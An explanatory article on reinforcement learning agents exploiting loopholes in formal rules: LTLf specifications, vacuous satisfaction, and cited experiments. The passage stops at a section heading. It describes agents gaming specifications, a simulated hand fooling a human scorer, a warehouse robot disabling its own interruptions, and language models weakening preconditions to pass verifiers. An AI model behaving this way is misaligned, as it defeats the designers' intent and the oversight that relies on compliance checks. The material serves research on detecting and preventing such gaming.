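# How Reinforcement Learning Agents Find Loopholes in Explicit Rules

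## Explicit rules in reinforcement learning, and what counts as a loophole

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat champions at Go and poker, to control robots, and to improve language models at mathematics and coding. The reward seldom covers everything a designer cares about, so designers often add explicit rules, which are written conditions on behaviour that a program can check, such as "never enter a hole". Training then pushes the agent toward the highest reward it can get while those rules are in force.

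Rules often still serve their purpose under that pressure. But sometimes training produces a loophole, which is behaviour that complies with a rule as written but defeats what the rule-writer wanted it to secure. The outcome depends on details that a plain-language rule doesn't specify, especially exactly what the rule requires of a run and how compliance affects training.

### How an agent learns

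At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and a probability and a reward for every transition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This causes problems for rules, because they often concern how the agent reached a state.

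A policy is the agent's learned way of choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run. Most set-ups discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t moves after the first by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward for reaching a goal therefore counts for more when the agent takes a shorter route.

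Take a delivery robot on a floor of eight cells:

| mat | start | mud | office |
|---|---|---|---|
| tile | tile | tile | tile |

The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It earns 10 for entering the office, which ends the run, and nothing for any other move. With γ = 0.9, the straight route through the mud takes two moves and is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9. The longer route over the tiles takes four moves and is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

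Those two figures are also Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the starting cell "right" has a Q-value of 9 and "down" has 7.29, so the best policy goes right. Q-learning, a common training method, finds these numbers without a map of the floor. It starts from a table of guesses and corrects one entry after every move:

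Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the new state, and α a learning rate that sets how far each correction goes. With α = 0.5 and a table full of zeros, the robot's first step from the mud into the office raises that entry from 0 to 5. The next time the robot steps from the start into the mud, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Value spreads backwards from the goal until the table settles. Nothing in the update refers to what the designer intended. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that policies in general optimize the implemented reward rather than the designer's intent.

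### From states to symbols, and from symbols to a verdict

Suppose the designer wants no mud in the office and writes the rule "Do not enter the office until you have been on the mat." A program can check this rule only if it can detect when the robot is on the mat. The labelling function makes this possible by mapping each state to the symbols that are true there. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to a set of event detectors. On the robot's floor, it assigns "mat", "mud" and "office" to the three cells with those names and no symbol to the others. The sequence of labels from a run is called its trace. If the robot goes to the mat, back to the start, through the mud and into the office, the trace is "nothing, mat, nothing, mud, office". Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, stresses that a formula can refer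 to events in the environment only through labels, which means a rule cannot cover anything that has no label.

Designers commonly write such rules in LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, worked out what becomes of an older logic for endless runs when every run stops, and later work on rules for learning agents builds on theirs. LTLf takes the ordinary "not", "and" and "or" and adds four operators, each of which looks from the present position toward the end of the trace:

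- **Always p** (written G p): p holds now and at every later position.
- **Eventually p** (F p): p holds now or at some later position.
- **Next p** (X p): there is a next position, and p holds there. At the last position of a trace this is false whatever p may be.
- **p until q** (p U q): q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that one.

In LTLf, the robot's rule becomes "not office until mat", which changes its meaning slightly. A robot that stays out of the office all day without touching the mat obeys the English rule but breaks the LTLf one, because "until" requires it to touch the mat eventually. A designer who wants to allow this behavior has to add "or always not office".

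To check a rule during a run, a program has to track the rule's status. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) does this with a deterministic finite automaton, which can be built for any LTLf formula. The automaton reads one label at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and ends in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. The automaton for the mat rule has three states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "satisfied" if it reads the label "mat" or to "broken" if it reads "office", and stays in "waiting" on any other label. Once it reaches "satisfied" or "broken", it stays there. Bacchiani instead rewrites the formula after each label into the condition that the rest of the run must meet. For the mat rule, this condition is always the original formula, "true" or "false", which correspond to "waiting", "satisfied" and "broken".

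The agent also needs this state as input. In the starting cell, the best compliant move is left if the robot has not yet visited the mat and right if it has. A policy that took only the cell as input would have to act the same way both times. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add the automaton's state to the agent's own, which makes "start, waiting" and "start, satisfied" different states. The combined process is Markov again, ordinary Q-learning works on it, and its best policies correspond to the best policies for the original problem.

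Four routes through the floor then look like this:

| Route | Moves | Rule | Mud in the office | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the mud | 2 | broken | yes | 9.00 |
| Mat, back, then the mud | 4 | satisfied | yes | 7.29 |
| Tiles, without the mat | 4 | broken | no | 7.29 |
| Mat, then the tiles | 6 | satisfied | no | 5.90 |

Of the routes that satisfy the rule, the better one has the agent wipe its wheels while they are still clean and then drive through the mud. The automaton reaches "satisfied" at the mat, and no later label can change that. The trace contains the label "mud", but the formula doesn't include it because the designer pictured the mat in the doorway and wrote the rule for that layout.

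### Ways of making a rule count

A formula affects learning only if designers connect it to the training process. Bacchiani notes that some researchers use formulas only to test agents after training, in which case an agent complies by luck or because its reward happens to favour compliance. Designers who want more reliable compliance can use several methods to build the formula into training.

Designers can reward an agent when its trace satisfies the formula that expresses a rule. The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues adds such rewards to the agent's ordinary reward. In their paper, a robot at a party receives its ordinary reward for serving drinks and snacks. The bolt adds a reward for keeping alcohol from minors, even though the robot's own sensors don't detect anyone's age.

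Designers can penalise violations by subtracting from the reward when the agent breaks the rule. The penalty must be large enough to change the agent's choice. On the robot's floor, a penalty of 1 for entering the office unwiped leaves the straight route at 8.1, which is still the best option. Only a penalty above 1.9 makes the robot choose another route.

They can limit average violations, by setting a violation budget and telling the training process to maximise reward among policies that stay inside it.

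Rules can rank above reward, so that no amount of reward makes up for an expected violation. Alcaraz describes an agent that learns a second table of Q-values for expected violations, discards the actions that score badly in it, and uses reward only to choose among the rest.

Finally, they can block actions. A shield is a program between the agent and the world that replaces any action that, according to its model of the world, could break a rule. In the robot example, it would stop the robot from going through the office door if it had not been on the mat.

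Each of these methods gets the robot onto the mat if it is set strictly enough and any reward for compliance is given once, at the end of the run. But none of them keeps mud out of the office. The route that crosses both the mat and the mud fully satisfies the rule and earns a return of 7.29, compared with 5.90 for the clean compliant route. Stricter enforcement doesn't change this, because the problem is what the rule counts as compliance.

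### Three conditions for a loophole

A loophole is a way of behaving that meets three conditions.

1. **Compliance.** The behaviour satisfies the rule as written.
2. **Defeat.** The behaviour defeats the intent, meaning what the rule-writer wanted the rule to secure, and there is evidence of that intent besides the rule's own wording.
3. **Selection.** Optimization settled on the behaviour because it paid. It earned more than the best behaviour that would have satisfied the rule and served the intent as well.

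The selection condition needs the most defence, because mud in the office is just as bad if it got there by accident. The condition separates accidents from systematic effects of training, which are the concern when rules are put under strong optimization. Bacchiani works with runs of fixed length and no discounting. If the robot's designer did the same, and the run was long enough for every route, all four routes would be worth exactly 10. A robot that wiped its wheels and then drove through the mud would have done so only because the learning algorithm broke a tie at random. The rule would still have a gap, but training again from a different random start might well give a clean route, whereas with γ = 0.9 more training only makes the muddy route more certain.

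Psychologists give a very similar account of loopholes in people. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, begin with a child whose mother does not want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. The child piles the toys on the bed and goes on playing. In their survey, 260 parents reported on 425 children, 60% of whom used loopholes or had done so earlier, typically from the age of five or six. In another experiment, 55 adults expected a child who found a loophole to get into less trouble than one who flatly refused, by about two-thirds of a point on a four-point scale. *Loopholes*, a later and longer article, adds that people expect loopholes mostly where someone's goals conflict with those of the person giving the order and where refusing has bad consequences. A reinforcement learning agent under a rule is often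 in that position, because its reward conflicts with the intent behind the rule and the penalty or the shield discourages open violation.

Unlike the child, who knows what her mother meant, the agent may not understand the intent behind its rule. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece et al., 2023) insists on this difference. It argues that systems that game their objectives never work out the intent and then decide to act on another reading. They just maximise what they were given to maximise, so "cheating" is the wrong word for it. This is plainly right for a table of Q-values. The claim is shakier for language models, since they can often explain what an instruction was for, and Murthy and colleagues themselves found that two models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, reliably invented loopholes on request. The three conditions deliberately leave the question open.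 They cover the behaviour, the intent of the person who wrote the rule, and the pressure that selected the behaviour, and they apply whether or not the agent has any idea of the rule's purpose.

### Near neighbours

Four other things can look like loopholes and fail at least one condition.

A plain violation is not a loophole, because the agent does not comply with the rule. The robot that drives through the mud into the office has broken the rule, and any monitor with working labels will detect it. A violation can also be harmless. The robot that skips the mat and keeps to the tiles breaks the rule but brings in no mud. Alcaraz makes a finer distinction that matters for rules with exceptions. An agent fails to comply with a norm whenever it does what the norm prohibits, but it violates the norm only if no exception has suspended it.

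Much of the best-known misbehaviour in reinforcement learning exploits a flawed reward rather than an explicit rule. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. In a boat-racing game, the agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled among the same few blocks instead of finishing the race. The paper calls these loopholes too, in a broad sense that covers the whole specification of a task. The narrower sense, limited to explicit rules, is useful because an agent that exploits a rule still passes the compliance check, which misleads anyone who relies on it. A flawed reward provides no such assurance that the agent behaved properly. The distinction blurs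 when a designer turns a rule into part of the reward, because the agent can then exploit the reward as well as the rule's wording.

A deadlock occurs when every available action breaks some rule. If the robot's floor had a second rule, "be in the office by the third move", no policy could satisfy both rules, because the quickest route by way of the mat takes four moves. The robot would have to break one, and the fault would lie with the pair of rules. Alcaraz points to earlier experiments by Neufeld, whose agent committed violations in deadlocks that it could have avoided. Steering into a deadlock because the violation there carries a low penalty would be an objectionable trick, but a count of violations would still include the violation.

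A surprising solution is not a loophole if it does what the designers intended. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a stone, Move 37, that looked like a blunder. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the recollection of David Silver of the AlphaGo team that players first suspected the operator of a mistake. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, and teachers of the game allow it only on the third or fourth. It broke a convention of human play, but nobody had written that convention into the program as a rule, and the move helped to win the game, which was exactly what the program's makers wanted. The same search for reward produced both Move 37 and the upside-down Lego block, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective way to tell good from bad. They are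 right that nothing in the optimization distinguishes the two. Telling them apart requires separate evidence of what the designers intended.

### How anyone can know the intent

If only the rule was written down, the defeat condition could let people call any unwelcome result a loophole. Several kinds of evidence can help prevent this, though each has a weakness.

The designer may have stated the purpose somewhere, such as in a code comment, a paper's description of the task, or the preamble of a regulation. For the Lego arm, the goal of stacking one block on the other was on record. Experimenters can go further and fix the intent before they start. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds an environment with two objectives, a proxy that the agent trains on and a true one that the experimenter keeps for measurement, so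 the gap between them is known exactly. This makes the experiment less realistic. Experimenters can use a planted gap to study how an agent behaves once a gap exists, but they learn very little from it about how often designers leave one by accident.

Later amendments are also evidence of what a rule was meant to do. A designer who rewrites the mat rule as "after any mud, no office until the mat" has shown what the first version was for. But amendments can contradict each other, and then they don't establish a single intent. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited τ²-bench, a test in which language models handle customer requests under a company's written policy. The airline policy bars flight changes on basic economy tickets, but it lets any customer upgrade the cabin and allows flight changes on upgraded tickets. It doesn't specify whether an agent may upgrade a ticket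 in order to change its flights. When the maintainers revised the benchmark, they set the expected answers for two tasks that depend on this clause. They permitted upgrading and then changing flights in one task and refused it in the other, without changing the policy.

Demonstrations show the wanted behaviour directly, but never all of it. If the designer drives the robot to the mat and then over the tiles, the robot might learn "keep the wheels clean", "stay on the tiles" or "take six moves". Human judgments of finished runs have a different weakness, because people can judge only what they see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which convinced the person scoring it that it had grasped the object.

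The remaining test is to ask the designer whether they would change the rule after seeing the behaviour. This is the most widely usable test because it requires no foresight or prior documents, but the designer must also explain their reason. A game's publisher may ban a winning strategy because matches have become dull to watch, which doesn't show whether the strategy defeated any rule's purpose when it was legal. The designer's answer is evidence of intent only if they would have given the same answer when writing the rule, had someone described the behaviour to them then.

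### Borderline cases

The airline policy provides another hard case. An agent may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but the policy doesn't specify whether it may cancel the booking and make a new one, though each step is allowed by itself. Cao ran three models four times each on 50 airline tasks. On the tasks with this gap, some runs took the workaround and others refused it, and Cao considers both defensible. The workaround meets the compliance condition. Nobody can say whether it meets the defeat condition, because the airline exists only inside a benchmark and its maintainers have not settled what the clause is for. Cao also did not train the models on these tasks, so there is no sign that optimization favored the workaround because it earned more reward. Cao calls such a gap in the text a "policy loophole", but under the three conditions it is an ambiguity. It would become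 a loophole if the airline made the clause's purpose clear and training for customer satisfaction kept producing the workaround.

The retail policy in the same audit also had two gaps, but no model exploited either one in 114 tasks, because the software moves a modified order out of "pending" status and rejects any further change. Cao warns that two domains are too few to separate the effect of a simpler policy from that of stricter software.

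A second case concerns motive. Alcaraz recalls that dog adoptions rose during the Covid-19 lockdowns, partly because people wanted a lawful reason to go outside. Suppose one neighbour adopts a dog for the walks and another adopts one after wanting a dog for years. Both comply with the rule and behave identically, but the selection condition distinguishes them because the first would not have adopted without the lockdown. A designer can try to make the same comparison for an artificial agent by training it again without the rule. Without the mat rule, the delivery robot never goes near the mat, so its detour exists only to satisfy the rule's wording. This comparison can mislead, because Bacchiani proves that a training objective and a weakened version of it can share the same perfect policies. Any difference between the two trained agents may then result from how the algorithm broke a tie.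 The comparison is sound on the robot's floor because the values differ, at 9 without the rule and 7.29 with it.

The third case is behaviour that gathers at or just below a numerical limit, which *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) lists as a type of loophole called the "boundary case exploit". Compliance and selection are not in doubt here, since the limit is what makes that spot attractive. Defeat depends on the limit's purpose. A driver who keeps to 50 where the limit is 50 does something the authority decided to accept. But a payer who splits one large transfer into six, each a little under the sum that triggers a report, deprives the authority of the information it set the threshold to get. Both produce the same bunching in the data, so counting cases near the limit cannot distinguish them.

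## Satisfying a conditional rule by never triggering it

The mat rule applied to every run, but many rules apply only after something has happened, such as "whenever you spill something, mop it up". That condition is the rule's trigger. In LTLf, such a rule usually has the form "always, if p, then eventually q", written G(p → F q). An agent can satisfy it by letting p happen and then doing q, or by making sure that p never happens.

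The shortcut works because, in logic, the statement "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. If p is false at every position in a trace, the statement is true at every position regardless of q, so "always" holds. This is called vacuous satisfaction. For example, a robot that never spills anything satisfies the mopping rule even if it cannot mop.

Never triggering the rule is often a good result. Suppose the delivery robot's designer replaces the mat rule with "whenever you drive through mud, wipe your wheels afterwards", or G(mud → F mat). The straight route now breaks the rule because the run ends at the office before the robot has wiped its wheels. Wiping before crossing the mud breaks it too. The robot could cross the mud, turn back to the mat and finish over the tiles, but that takes eight moves and is worth only 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78. Keeping to the tiles is still worth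 7.29, so the trained robot does that and never triggers the rule. The office stays clean, which is all the designer wanted.

The same logic is less welcome when a shop robot follows the rule "whenever a customer complains, fetch the manager". If fetching the manager reduces the robot's reward, it could learn to block the way to the complaints desk so customers can't complain. Its traces would satisfy the rule as completely as the delivery robot's traces satisfy the mud rule, and a compliance check would pass both.

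### Testing whether a clause did any work

Bacchiani shows how to tell vacuous compliance from the ordinary kind, using FrozenLake, a standard practice problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. One square on the map carries the label "act" and another the label "reset". The formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

or, in words, reach the goal, never enter a hole, and whenever act happens, eventually reset. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same return. The red path crosses act and later reset, while the blue path never touches act. A report of success rates and returns would be identical for both.

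The test asks what would have happened to a successful run if resetting had been impossible:

1. Take a run that satisfies the formula.
2. Replace "reset" in the formula with "false". Nothing can make "eventually false" true, so the last clause now holds only if act never happens. The formula becomes F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.
3. Check the same run against this harder formula. The blue path still passes, so the reset requirement did no work on it. The red path fails, so its compliance depended on the reset.
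4. Repeat this for all the policy's successful runs. The vacuity score is the share of them that did not need the reset.

If a policy satisfies the formula in 80 of 100 runs, and 20 of those 80 needed the reset, its vacuity score is 60/80, or 0.75. Failed runs don't count, so a policy that never succeeds has no score. To test a symbol on the "if" side of a clause, such as act, the auditor replaces it with "true" instead, because the replacement must make the formula harder to satisfy.

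Engineers developed this kind of test for checking chip designs. They used model checkers, programs that determine whether every possible run of a design satisfies a formula, and found that some formulas passed for the wrong reason. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. The paper credits Beatty and Bryant with describing the problem in 1994 under the name "antecedent failure". It also quotes researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found in 1997 that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always indicated a real problem.

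*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity. It finds no equivalent check for the scripts and test suites that decide whether an agent has finished its work. For example, a test suite with no tests in it satisfies the condition "every test passes."

A vacuous pass need not mean trouble in a learned policy, although in IBM's experience it always did. Chip designers write a rule about requests because they expect requests, so a model without any is probably wrong. The delivery robot's designer wrote a rule about mud without wanting any. Even hardware engineers dismissed some of the vacuity their tools reported, so in *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) narrowed the search to an extended form of antecedent failure. In their experience, that form always indicated a problem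 in the design, its environment or the property.

### Did the environment force it?

A high vacuity score may come from the environment rather than from training, because there may be no route to the goal that crosses act. Bacchiani checks this with the environmental floor, which is the lowest vacuity score any policy could have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In a small environment, a program can compute the floor exactly by listing every plan of action or by solving a series of linear programs. A floor of 1 means that no policy that meets this probability could exercise the clause. The FrozenLake floor is 0 because the red path exists.

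The environmental floor doesn't depend on reward. In the delivery example it is also 0, because the robot can take the eight-move route through the mud and back to the mat. But that route lowers the return by 2.51, so no well-trained robot would take it. A policy can therefore score far above the floor simply because exercising the clause would reduce its return too much.

For this reason Bacchiani also compares each policy with others that do about equally well. The comparison group contains learned policies whose probability of satisfying the formula is within 0.02 of the policy's own and whose task return differs from the policy's by at most 5% of the range of returns. The policy's excess is its vacuity score minus the average score of the rest of the group. A policy that scores 1 in a group whose other members average 0.6 has an excess of +0.4.

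### What training did to the reset clause

Bacchiani trained Q-learning agents on FrozenLake under three rewards, with 50 random seeds for each. The task-only reward was FrozenLake's own and ignored the formula. The sparse acceptance reward paid once, at the end, if the run satisfied the whole formula. The shaped reward added payments during the run as the agent moved closer to satisfying the formula and took them back when it moved away. These payments cancel out over a full run except for a difference between successful and failed endings, so the shaped reward has the same best policies as the sparse one. (Less careful payments during a run can reward an agent for time when a rule is not even in force.)

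| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Under the sparse reward, 44 of the 50 policies had a positive excess. Excess is a relative measure, but the average scores also give absolute counts. The map is deterministic, so a fixed policy takes the same path every time and scores either 0 or 1. The averages therefore imply that avoidance was common under all three rewards but far more so under the sparse one. There, 44 of 50 policies avoided act, compared with 28 of 49 under the task-only reward (one policy failed the formula and has no score) and 24 of 50 under the shaped reward.

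Bacchiani does not identify the cause. One likely explanation is that, early in training, an agent that happens to step on *act* often misses *reset* and gets no reward, while an agent that misses *act* is rewarded as soon as it reaches the goal. The Q-values along the blue path would then rise first, and nothing later would favour the red path, because both paths give the same reward.

The blue path is not a loophole. It fails the selection condition because it earns no more than the red path, and it fails the defeat condition because the reset clause belongs to a demonstration and nobody was relying on it. The experiment does show that the form of the reward can push learners toward avoiding a trigger even when they gain nothing by it. If the detour to reset took one extra move and each move reduced the agent's reward, every optimal policy under the task reward would avoid act.

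The Taxi results may be an example of this. In this standard problem, an agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. Bacchiani added a rule that whenever a maintenance warning comes on, the taxi must eventually visit a maintenance location. All 15 learned policies (five seeds per reward, 22 steps per run) avoided the warning, so none had to make the visit. Bacchiani attributes this to the environment, not the training method. The uniform results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the warning were avoidable and the detour were not worth making.

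OfficeWorld, in which an agent delivers coffee and mail to an office, produced two more kinds of vacuity. One rule prohibited stepping on the decorations, and every method learned a route that avoided them with no drawback. Another rule allowed the agent to collect the coffee and the mail in either order. Each policy settled on one order, so the clause for the other order was never triggered. All the policies complied and earned equal returns, each clause was idle in roughly half of them, and the choice of reward made no detectable difference. No designer would object to this second kind of vacuity, because an either/or rule is meant to leave one option unused.

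### When avoiding the trigger defeats the rule

Avoiding a trigger is harmless when it also removes the reason for the duty. A robot that must wipe off dirt after driving through mud has no dirt to wipe off if it stays out of the mud. Avoidance becomes a loophole when the reason for the duty remains and avoiding the trigger earns the agent more reward than carrying out the duty. For example, a shop robot that must respond to complaints could block the complaints desk, which would stop the complaints but leave the customers unhappy.

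*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates this with a maze. The paper studies programs that build a controller directly from a formula of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system achieves its goals". The maze has six cells and two robots, which both have to pass through the same two middle cells. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The formula assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the remaining two corners, because otherwise it could park in the middle and make the task impossible.

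The robots were meant to take turns, but the synthesis tool slugs found a different solution. Once the other robot had moved to the upper part of the maze, the controlled robot drove into the lower left corner, which the other robot needed to visit, and stayed there forever. This made the assumption false and the formula true, so the controlled robot never had to visit its own corners again. Majumdar and colleagues write that such solutions "satisfy the letter of the specification but not its intent", and that synthesis tools produce them regularly. The selection condition is missing because the tool had no reward to maximise and just returned a controller that satisfied the formula. A learner penalised for each move would meet that condition, because parking takes fewer moves than driving back and forth.

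Majumdar and colleagues propose to fix this by requiring that, at every point in every run, the other robot still has some way to complete its rounds. With this requirement, their algorithm finds the turn-taking solution, and its running time grows with problem size at the same rate as before. They also prove that no rewriting of the original formula could achieve this, because a formula of that kind is evaluated on one run at a time, whereas the new requirement concerns what else could have happened from each point in the run.

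*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, includes an off-switch problem that comes closer to a full loophole. A robot crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the way it must pass through a corridor tile that interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the run ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions. The designers wanted the robot to "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", which exist to prevent collisions with other workers in the corridor.

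Suppose a rule for this warehouse reads "whenever you are interrupted, stay where you are". A robot that presses the button is never interrupted, so it satisfies the rule vacuously in every run. The workers are still in the corridor, so the reason for the interruptions remains. Pressing also raises the robot's expected reward, because it removes an even chance of losing the 50 points. All three conditions for a loophole therefore hold. A penalty for breaking the rule would not help, because this robot never breaks it. When Bacchiani trained agents in a copy of this warehouse on the task reward alone, they pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds.

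### Where the rule held

The rule Bacchiani tested in the warehouse was "reach the goal and never press the button". It has no "if", so agents can't satisfy it by avoiding a trigger. Agents trained on it, with either the sparse or the shaped reward, did not press the button in any of the 50 seeds. They satisfied the whole rule in half their runs, which is the best possible result because interruptions stop them from reaching the goal in the other half.

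The agents received the sparse and shaped rewards only for satisfying the formula, without the task reward that had made the button attractive. They still learned to cross the warehouse because the formula includes reaching the goal. This shows that Q-learning can follow a well-written rule when the rule is the whole objective, but not how large a reward for compliance would have to be to outweigh a conflicting task reward.

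Turning a rule into a reward also helps only if the agent can learn from that reward. Bacchiani ran the same comparison on other published problems, including two grids from research on shields. On these grids, agents must visit coloured squares while avoiding walls and either bombs or a moving enemy. The table shows how many training runs ended in a policy with the highest achievable compliance.

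| Problem | Task reward only | Sparse reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch warehouse | at most 3 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 9×9 grid with bombs | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9 grid with an enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Absent supervisor | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Whisky and gold | 27 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

On the two coloured grids, the sparse reward produced no compliant policy even after two million practice runs, while the shaped reward needed at most 3,000. An agent that is rewarded only for a fully compliant run learns nothing until it happens to complete one, which on these grids takes a long sequence of correct moves. The whisky problem was milder because a drink on the way to the gold makes the agent's later moves unreliable. The best policy under the task reward therefore already avoids the drink, and longer training with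 that reward found it.

In the absent-supervisor problem, the agent cannot control whether the conditional rule is triggered. Chance decides at the start of each run whether a supervisor is present, and a certain tile brings a punishment only when one is. The rule requires the agent to behave just as well when the supervisor is away. Since the agent cannot prevent the supervisor's absence, it must learn the required behaviour to satisfy the rule, and only agents with the shaped reward did.

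### Making the trigger happen

Even when avoidance is harmless, a delivery robot that always keeps to the tiles provides no evidence of what it would do if someone pushed it into the mud. In tabular Q-learning, the entries for "muddy, wiping still owed" may have been updated rarely or never, so the robot might well drive straight to the office without wiping. Bacchiani therefore advises designers to add tests that force the trigger and, when two policies perform equally well, to prefer the one that exercises the clause.

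Forcing the trigger in a test is different from requiring it in the rule. If the designer added "eventually mud" to the mud rule, the robot would have to take the eight-move route and get dirty just so it could clean itself. Adding "eventually a complaint" to the shop robot's rule would be just as silly, because the designer wants customers to be able to complain, whether or not any do. That requirement is about which runs are possible, like the one Majumdar and colleagues added to the maze.

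Sometimes a second rule forces an agent to trigger the first. In a water-tank problem from the same research on shields, a controller must keep the tank from overflowing or running dry, and whenever it opens or closes the valve, it must leave the valve in that position for a few steps. The controller could satisfy the valve rule vacuously by never touching the valve, but it has to switch the valve to keep the water level within limits. Agents that Bacchiani trained on these rules complied almost every time, with a vacuity score of 0 for both switching clauses.

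### Why deleting a clause and retraining can mislead

The obvious way to test whether a clause influenced training is to retrain with a weaker one. In FrozenLake, replacing "reset" with "true" makes the last clause true of every run, so the formula only requires the agent to reach the goal and never enter a hole. If agents trained on the weaker formula behaved differently, it would be natural to attribute the difference to the reset clause.

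But Bacchiani's theorem gives conditions under which a tie-break could produce the same difference. If every run that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1, then that policy also satisfies the weak formula with probability 1. The sparse and shaped rewards both rise with the probability of satisfaction, which cannot exceed 1, so the policy is optimal under both formulas.

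The deletion experiment is unsound for most parts of the published rules that Bacchiani examined. The audit covered 173 specifications from two well-known projects on training agents with formal task descriptions, and tried to weaken each of the 4,526 parts of their formulas separately. In 3,482 cases, the weakened formula was the same as one produced by weakening another part, so a change in behaviour could not be attributed to either part. Another check flagged 1,297 parts, including some of the same ones, because the whole formula trivially depends on them. Only 631 parts, about 14%, passed the basic screen. The audit involved no training, so it does not show how often agents satisfy rules by never triggering them.

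A sounder experiment uses two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. On the same FrozenLake map, Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the act square and 50 to avoid it, with the same task return available to both groups. Every agent met its own objective. On a standard statistical measure of distance, the groups differed by 0.618 in where they spent their time, well above the 0.026 threshold for differences due to chance. The formula in the reward can therefore change an agent's behavior. But the experiment compares opposite commands, so it doesn't measure how much the original reset clause contributed.

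All these environments are small enough for a table to hold every Q-value, so the floors and optimal policies can be computed exactly. The finding that the reward changes vacuity among equally good policies comes from a single FrozenLake map. Bacchiani found the same effect with rewards ten times larger and smaller, a different learning algorithm and other learning settings, so it is unlikely to depend on one configuration. How often it happens in large neural networks is unknown. Researchers could estimate a network's vacuity score from sampled runs, but they would have to approximate the floor and the comparison group.

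### When a language model writes the condition

The same problem arises when language models write computer-checked code. A specification for a piece of code is a conditional rule stating that if the input meets the precondition, the output must meet the postcondition. A model that writes the precondition can make it impossible to meet. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write specifications for existing programs and point out that a precondition of "false" allows any behaviour. A verifier, which proves that code meets its specification, would accept a specification with that precondition for every program.

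One remedy is to reward a specification for rejecting wrong outputs. Developers can run the program on sample inputs, change the outputs to wrong ones, and reward the model according to the share of these wrong input-output pairs that its specification rejects. For example, a program might return the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects one of four wrong pairs. Adding that the result must come from the list raises this to three. The specification still accepts the fourth pair, an empty list with the output 99, because no clause applies to empty lists.

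On a benchmark unlike the training data, output from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than output from a model trained only to imitate examples, and its specifications scored about 26% higher on completeness (both relative gains). However, Huang and colleagues' method measures a specification against the program, so a complete specification of a faulty program describes the faulty behavior.

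Even when people write the specification, a model can cheat if it can edit the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists strengthening a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs among the ways to pass a verifier by cheating. The paper's training system compares the submitted specification with the original and penalises any change. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, a partial attempt that leaves it unchanged between 0 and 1, and a proof of an altered specification between −1 and 0. With this check in place, training raised the share of verified programs on unseen code-generation problems from 66.1% to 93.5%. The check doesn't help if the person who wrote the precondition left out the difficult inputs, because the model can then earn full marks without handling them.

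## Rewards for compliance that make delay pay

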